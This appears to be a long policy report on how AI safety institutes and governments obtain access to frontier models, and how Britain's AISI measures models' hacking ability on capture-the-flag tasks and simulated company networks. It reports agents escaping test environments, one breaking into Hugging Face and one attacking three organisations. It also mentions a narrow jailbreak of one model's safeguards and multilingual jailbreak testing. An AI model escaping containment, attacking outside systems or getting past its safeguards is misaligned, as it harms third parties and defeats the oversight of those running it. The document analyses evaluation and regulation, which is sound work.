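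AISI can already offer these firms Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. Inspect works on public models, so a dispute over unreleased ones wouldn't make it less useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to do more research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

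They acknowledge that supporting an industry would take AISI beyond its present remit as a research body, which would require a political decision, and that new duties could overstretch its technical staff. The risk of overstretch is serious, since Koopman reported in September that several employees had taken leave for stress.

Early access may also be harder to replace than Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest. It helps AISI recruit specialists who could earn more at a developer, and it keeps AISI's tests up to date with the newest models. An institute that gave it up might gradually get worse at its other work too. Their proposals are more useful as a backup in case an institute loses early access than as a substitute for it.

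### The international network and its joint tests

Other institutes have long worked without the access that AISI temporarily lost. Many of them work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. Its ten members at that point were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes, though having an institute doesn't make a country a member.

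The network has no power to obtain models from developers. Its first three joint exercises relied heavily on open-weight models, which every participant could run.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, led by the US, the UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
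| February 2025, led by Singapore | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm |
| July 2025, led by Singapore and the UK | Open-weight and closed models | Agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and hacking tasks | Testing agents raises unsettled questions of method |

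The February 2025 exercise covered ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Both AI models and people marked the answers, and the reliability of the AI markers also varied. The participants concluded that testers needed translations suited to local culture and clearer instructions for human markers. These findings affect how far a single institute's results can be trusted, because a developer's safeguards could pass a test in English but still let a user get the same forbidden help in another language, and no one institute is likely to have staff who can check all ten.

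The July 2025 exercise was more explicitly a trial of methods. The participants were more interested in learning how to run comparable tests of agents than in which model did best. The exercises therefore reveal little about the danger of any unreleased model. They are more useful for judging whether institutes in two countries would get the same results from testing the same model, which matters if governments are to accept each other's results instead of repeating every test.

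The network's members have not yet fully agreed on methods. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters in April 2026 that Britain would publish best practice at the network's July meeting. AISI's summary of that meeting, held in Seoul, says the members are continuing to outline best practice and lists open questions. CEPA warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies could face confusing and overlapping evaluations. That would also give developers a defensible reason to turn smaller institutes away.

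### Agreements between institutes

AISI also works with individual countries. Its April 2024 agreement with the American institute was unusually ambitious because it provided for sharing access to models and exchanging staff. AISI describes its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute more modestly, as collaboration on good evaluation practice and the sharing of research findings. In June 2026, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI. Kendall had named Germany, France and Canada among the "middle powers" Britain wanted to work with.

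Under agreements like the one with Australia, AISI could share what it learns from unreleased models without sharing access to the models. Australian testers could prepare better to test the public version of a model if they knew which hacking tasks had become too easy or which faults had spoiled a test. How much AISI may share presumably depends on its confidentiality terms with each developer, which are private.

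Institutes can do more on their own with open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. AISI also found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

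An institute that tests a closed model at its public launch therefore still gets some warning before anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability, though less than it used to. Testing before launch adds a few weeks of warning and a chance to influence the release. It matters most for models like Mythos 5.1, because other institutes that wait for a public launch may never get one.

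## Legal powers to demand access

When a developer or a foreign government cuts off voluntary access, an institute needs a law behind it to get the model back. Arguments about such laws often run together four different powers:

1. A power to require information obliges a developer to hand over documents and test results or to answer questions.
2. A power to require access obliges it to let officials, or experts they appoint, run the model.
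3. A power to require a test before release makes testing a condition of launch, whether a public body, a private firm or the developer does the work.
4. A power to block release lets a government keep a model off the market or take it off again.

A government can hold some of these powers without the others. A regulator with only the first could read a developer's claim that a model would not help hackers, but could not check whether it was true. A regulator with only the fourth could stop a model but would have no right to examine it.

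| Power | European Commission | US federal government | Britain's AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require information | Yes | No AI law gives this power, though some states require reports | No |
| Require access | Yes | No | No |
| Require a test before release | Developers must evaluate the riskiest models themselves, but no official test has to come first | No | No |
| Block release | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds | No |

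### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists examples including chemical and biological incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and about 1.2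 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is over it.

The threshold only creates a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk after considering their measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools. The rules cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

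The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July and gave businesses more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Enforcement against general-purpose models still began on 2 August, as planned. The changes also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). This could help the office supervise agents, whose behaviour depends on their tools and permissions as well as on the model.

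Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a longer grace period, which generally runs until 2 August 2027, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out. Frontier developers replace their models so often that this exception will probably matter little for the most capable ones.

### How the Commission can demand a model

The European Commission would normally begin with written questions under Article 91 of the Act. *Article 92* then lets it evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after the Act's panel of independent scientists has raised an alert.

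Before an evaluation, the AI Office has to consult a board of representatives from the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access, where the two can agree on practical details. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may need them, since the unit that enforces these rules had 36 people by The Next Web's count.

The kind of access matters as much as the right to it. According to the law firm CMS, a draft of the Commission's detailed rules provided for access through APIs and to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The final rules took effect on 10 August. They cover the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A developer might still contest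 access to a helpful-only version, arguing that its weights differ from those of the product on sale and that it is therefore a separate model, never put on the market.

If an evaluation finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that "blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own". The Commission therefore wouldn't have to prove that a model was dangerous before fining a company for refusing access to it.

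A developer can launch a model without a licence and without waiting for the AI Office to test it. The Commission can act afterwards, which may be enough for a model released through an API but is much less useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

### The AI Office's first requests

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with developers informally until August 2026. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI was the first to offer the Commission direct access to its latest model, while Anthropic had met officials several times without making a similar offer. The Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. The compulsory powers were only weeks away by then, which may have helped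 persuade the company.

The first reported use of those powers was a set of information requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests in a September interview but did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She said that some developers had not received one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Companies that talk to the AI Office early therefore seem to avoid some formal requests.

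The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic began after their models escaped from test environments in the summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, the Commission said it was in talks with both companies, Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU.

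On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. The companies would be able to see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings in writing before it could fine them.

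All the reported uses so far are requests for information, the first of the four powers. The Commission has not yet announced an evaluation under Article 92, so nobody knows how quickly a reluctant developer would hand over a model, or in what form.

### Whether testing before release is exempt

Both companies may have a defence, because the escapes happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that gets out of a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree on this.

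The text of the EU AI Act gives the companies considerable support. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before that point.

Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that it covers some activity before launch. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. The mention of development would have little effect if everything before launch were exempt. Article 2 also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose,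 and neither developer intended its agents to attack outsiders.

The Commission may find it easier to argue that an escape is evidence of poor general procedures at a company, even if the escaped model itself was exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling other models in the EU, so they had to manage systemic risks properly. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

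The breadth of the exemption affects access as well as fines. If it is as broad as the companies' defenders suggest, the Commission has no right to see a model until its developer puts it on the EU market. Article 92 would then apply too late for the tests that institutes most want to run, including tests of models that developers are using internally. A narrower exemption would let the AI Office demand access to a model during development, a legal power that no other institute described here has.

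### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government can use export controls to block a model, despite the licensing disclaimer in Executive Order 14409. The Commerce Department's controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market that same month.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect without public consultation, and officials had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one required a licence only for foreign nationals' access, so Americans could still have used the models lawfully. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Americans lost access too because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

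Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations allow a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned of an unacceptable risk that this would happen, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

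Lawyers doubted that these provisions were broad enough to support the letter. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. It was also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export if the weights stay on the developer's computers. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

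The government's best reply is that access gives away some of the technology because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the regulations don't treat releasing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the code from the program. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. He thinks it applies most clearly to the model's weights and might also cover particular answers that would help someone build a cyber weapon. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the model from giving those answers.

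One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, claiming that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide the claim.

### What testing had shown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found the way around Fable's safeguards that worried officials. The model had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

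Anthropic and the government drew different conclusions from this. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. On the government's side, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable, according to Rozenshtein.

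Part of the disagreement is about whether the jailbreak was narrow, getting the model to do one forbidden thing, or universal, getting it to do a whole class of them. Anthropic said that testers who attacked Fable before its launch found no universal jailbreak. The Amazon technique seems to have been narrow. If other public models could do the same work, blocking Fable made little difference to what foreign hackers could do.

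The government has not published an assessment that would answer this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled that and mentioned CAISI, as S&P Global (2026) reports. It is unclear from his answer whether CAISI tested the Amazon technique before the letter went out. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI's own account of those tests isn't public. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, its findings are hard to reconcile with the order.

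### How the suspension ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

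In between, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and access to those models' safeguards. It also promised technical staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for their research.

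The US government can therefore block a model, at least for a while, but the power has limits. It applies only to foreigners, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans. It would probably be of little use against an open-weight model after release, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. A court might also find that it doesn't cover remote access.

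Even so, the power to block gave officials much of the leverage that a power to demand access would have. No law required Anthropic to share its next model early, but officials could keep two products off the market while the company decided what to offer. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew it had "tools" at its disposal if they didn't follow the route in the executive order.

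Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* went further, arguing that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. That was too broad a conclusion to draw from one letter to one company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But on 26 June another company said that at the government's request it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners.

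Two Democrats and two Republicans, worried by the lack of a procedure, asked Lutnick for his evidence and for the criteria he would use to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law required none for the type of letter the department had sent. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the department may have no better option than one-off private orders unless the government accepts broader safety rules.

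### The bills in Congress

Broader rules would need legislation. The Congressional Research Service points to a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Three newer proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026, deal with frontier models directly. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in how they would use the evaluation and blocking powers.

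Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is the clearest version of the third power, and it would probably give the regulator the first two as well, since the regulator could withhold approval until it had the documents and the model it wanted. A shortage of testers would delay every launch, whereas under the EU's system it only delays enforcement.

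Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act combines evaluations with a power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards. That gives officials flexibility to respond to new dangers. It could also make it unclear to developers which results would get a model blocked, which was one of the complaints about the order against Anthropic.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It goes furthest on access because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could reach models that only the developer's staff are using. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the recent rate of releases, developers could release and replace several generations of models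 before the evaluators arrived.

### Compulsory or voluntary access

The main argument for legal powers is that they stop a developer from withdrawing access when it becomes inconvenient. AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 in September and had no legal power to demand it. The EU waited months for an earlier Mythos model when it could rely only on persuasion. A law also treats developers alike, so a company that cooperates doesn't take on burdens that a less willing rival avoids. Anthropic, which has more experience than most of both voluntary and compulsory access, wants the same rules for all frontier developers.

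A legal right still depends on jurisdiction. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it probably never put the model on the EU market, and Article 92 would not have helped the Commission either. Governments have the best legal claim to a model when the developer wants to sell it in their markets. Enforcing that claim can also provoke trade retaliation. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law, and he might well respond the same way to a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic.

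Supporters of voluntary access say it is faster, and the summer's escapes allow a rough comparison. METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI, by invitation, investigating the Hugging Face incident. In December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the Commission was still assessing written replies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Commission has to build a case that would survive in court, and METR and Redwood could not query the model involved. Compulsion can also be very quick, as the American order shows, but that order was quick only because officials skipped most of the steps that would have made it fair.

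The argument that legal powers reduce candour is plausible but has less evidence behind it. A company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover has good reason to send every answer through its lawyers, and its engineers may stop mentioning problems that nobody has asked about. The AI Office seems to take this risk seriously. According to Wilson Sonsini, the office spent the year before enforcement holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and Virkkunen's choice of whom to question suggests that it still prefers dialogue where possible.

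Technical help is probably the hardest thing to compel. Testers need working software, the right settings and engineers who answer questions at short notice, and a company can obey a law while being slow to provide them. Anthropic's promise of staff and computing to the US government is a partial counterexample, because the company made it while officials controlled whether its models could return to sale. But Anthropic had already been working with American testers for nearly two years, so the pressure added to an existing relationship.

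These arguments support a modest legal minimum more than either system alone. A law could require developers to tell an institute about any new frontier model and give it access to the model for a fixed number of days before release, including a version without refusal training. Anything beyond that, such as engineers' time or access to internal tools, could stay voluntary. The EU comes closest to this arrangement, but its rules set no fixed period of access before release and may give it no right to the model until release day.

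## How institutes measure dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Once an institute has access to a model, by agreement or by law, its testers run two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what the model could do for a malicious user who was able to get its best performance. A safeguard evaluation measures how much effort that user would need to get past the model's refusals, filters and account controls.

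Capability and safeguard results mean little without each other. A model that can plan a cyber-attack is less dangerous if getting past its safeguards takes a skilled team several months than if it takes a teenager an afternoon, and weak safeguards matter little if the model knows nothing useful to criminals. Both kinds of test also tend to make a model look safer than it is, because testers who run out of time or ideas underestimate its capabilities or overestimate its safeguards.

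### Inspect and elicitation

A model's score on a hacking task depends partly on the harness that connects it to its tools. AISI uses Inspect, its own open-source testing software, which lets testers define a set of tasks, choose a model, give it tools, set up an isolated computer for it to work on, and score the result. They can then run the same test on another model with few changes, which makes comparisons fairer.

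McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used Inspect to give six models an identical set-up. McFadyen and most of the other researchers work at AISI. Their set-up runs as a loop:

1. The model reads the task and writes down what it plans to do.
2. It issues a command, such as one to run a short program.
3. Inspect runs the command on the isolated computer and adds the output to the record of the attempt.
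4. The model reads the record and chooses its next command, until it solves the task or uses up its budget.

Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the older part. A poor summary could leave out a password or clue that the model needed later, which can affect its score.

Elicitation means improving the set-up around a model until the model performs as well as it can. Testers rewrite prompts, add tools, fix faults and allow more computing time. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple techniques that suit many kinds of task. They treat their scores as a lower bound because an attacker with one target could build a more specialised set-up.

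Elicitation also involves removing obstacles that a real attacker might not face. AISI's *Incident Report*, on the events of July 2026, describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. AISI had allowed internet access so that its agents would have the tools an attacker would have. It has since tightened its controls on that access, which makes testing safer but could lower scores on tasks where an attacker would look something up.

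### Capture-the-flag tasks

In April 2026 AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed American officials. The tests began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system and return a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these exercises into four levels by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of a 70-task set that the institute uses for comparisons over time.

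| Level | Typical person able to solve the tasks | Tasks in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than ten years | 8 |

The tasks cover skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking codes and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Mythos Preview had five attempts at each practitioner and expert task. It could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, counting everything it read and wrote, including its reasoning.

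AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. The average doesn't show how the successes were spread across tasks, which would matter to a defender. If the model solved every task about three times in four, an attacker who kept trying would eventually solve them all. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, some kinds of target would be safe for now.

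Each of these tasks also tests a skill in isolation. A real attack on a company can take dozens of steps on several machines, and a model that is good at each step may still lose track of the plan.

### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test longer attacks. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate parts. The model starts with access to the network, explores it, and tries to work through 32 steps to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

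A modest gain in reliability can turn a model that never finishes a long chain of steps into one that sometimes does. A model that got each step right 90% of the time, and couldn't recover from a failure, would finish all 32 steps in only about 3% of its attempts. At 97% per step, it would finish in 38% of them. Models can often recover from failures, so their completion rates would be higher than these figures.

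Mythos Preview had ten attempts at the range, with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the range, and did so in three attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In the seven attempts it did not complete, Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total, and the three completed attempts account for 96 of those, which leaves 124 for the other seven. Most of the gap between the two models therefore came from the three attempts that Mythos Preview completed.

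The model failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office computers that lead to the machinery, so the test showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model. That checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic also supplied the newer checkpoint to its partners. Anyone who relied on AISI's April results would therefore have underestimated the version those partners later used, although its name had not changed.

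### How much ten attempts can show

A model that completes a task in three of ten attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of exactly three successes is 120 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)⁷, where 120 is the number of ways to choose which three of the ten attempts succeed.

| True success rate | Chance of exactly three successes in ten |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
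| 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 60% | 4% |

The result fits a true rate of 30% best, but a rate of 50% would also produce it fairly often. Statisticians usually give a range of rates that the result doesn't rule out, and here the standard 95% range is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would happen less than one time in 40, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare.

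The improvement from three completions to six is also uncertain, because two models that both succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, where the earlier version failed, makes a real improvement more likely.

More attempts at The Last Ones would give a more precise estimate of the model's performance on that cyber range, but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network. AISI needs more ranges to test that, and it had two in spring 2026.

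Some decisions don't require much precision, however. Even at 7%, an attacker who could keep trying would succeed about once in every 14 attempts. Failed attempts in a simulation only use computing time, but on a real network they might alert someone. A low success rate would therefore give much more protection to a company that monitors its network than to one that doesn't.

### Why more tokens raise scores

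A model with a larger token budget can go back after a dead end and try something else. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting past an obstacle with every 10 million tokens it spends. The same model would get past in 10% of attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens, 41% with 50 million and 65% with 100 million. These numbers are invented, but AISI saw a similar pattern on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its 100-million-token limit.

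McFadyen and colleagues studied the effect of larger budgets on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and hacking. Scores rose substantially on several sets, including the two hacking sets. Gains were weaker on the others, and other research has found that very long attempts sometimes make performance worse. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss part of the improvement between model generations.

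A score that stops rising is also hard to interpret. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, or a time limit or a bad summary may have stopped it from using the extra tokens well. The feedback a model gets also affects how to interpret its score. In the hacking tests, the software reported whether the model had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress. This seems fairly realistic, since an attacker generally knows whether a break-in has worked. It would be less realistic for a question whose answer the user couldn't check.

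McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish a curve of scores at different budgets and compare models at the same budget. The low end of the curve suggests what someone with little money could do, and the high end what a well-funded group could do. For hacking, the difference between the two may be small. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had said Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would make an attempt about $425. That is probably less than an expert would charge for 20 hours of work.

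### What the ranges leave out

In The Last Ones, nobody monitors the network, no security software responds to the attack, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with a foothold inside the network, where the builders deliberately placed weaknesses for it to find. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

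The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these simplifications. A defender who noticed the attack at the fifth step could disconnect the machine, and the model's skill at the remaining 27 steps would not matter. But criminals can look for badly protected companies instead of attacking well-defended ones, and The Last Ones may be a reasonable approximation of those easier targets.

The security company XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview, and this outside assessment was somewhat more mixed. According to The Decoder, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 and was especially good at reading source code. But it did worse at tasks that needed judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run.

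### Later models and Zero Energy

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released that spring, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its builders left no deliberate route in, so a model has to find a weakness they did not know about. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

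On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models completed the range in every attempt that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The last column of the table gives the result of the same 95% calculation as above.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed | True rates the result doesn't rule out |
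|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
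| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Success in every attempt is much stronger evidence than success in three of ten. GPT-6.2 Astra was also quicker and cheaper than its predecessor, with a median attempt that took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best attempt, which made the headlines, took five hours and cost $50.

The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. This struck AISI, which had not seen models do so in its ranges before. Knowing many published attacks would not have been enough, because nobody had planted a known weakness for the models to recognise.

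The result is limited because Zero Energy, despite its automated defences, has no security team, cloud systems or real users, and is smaller than most company networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but AISI accepts that they started roughly where an attacker already inside the network would. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a fairly secure network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

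OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI published before the launch of Astra. The first is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. The second is the ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating, and Zero Energy tests the second condition fairly directly.

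The first has less support. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model found and exploited several unknown flaws, including some in widely used software, but solved fewer than half of the medium and hard challenges and none of the hardest. Finding a way through a network of many connected systems may be easier for a model than breaking a particular product that its maker has spent years securing.

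### Measuring how long a model can work alone

A model that can work for hours without help is more useful to an attacker than one that needs an expert beside it. Institutes call this ability autonomy. Cyber ranges measure it to some extent, but their results also depend on hacking skill. AISI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record of steps alone whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

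AISI also measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter hacking tasks, then records how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths. From this, it calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes of human working time.

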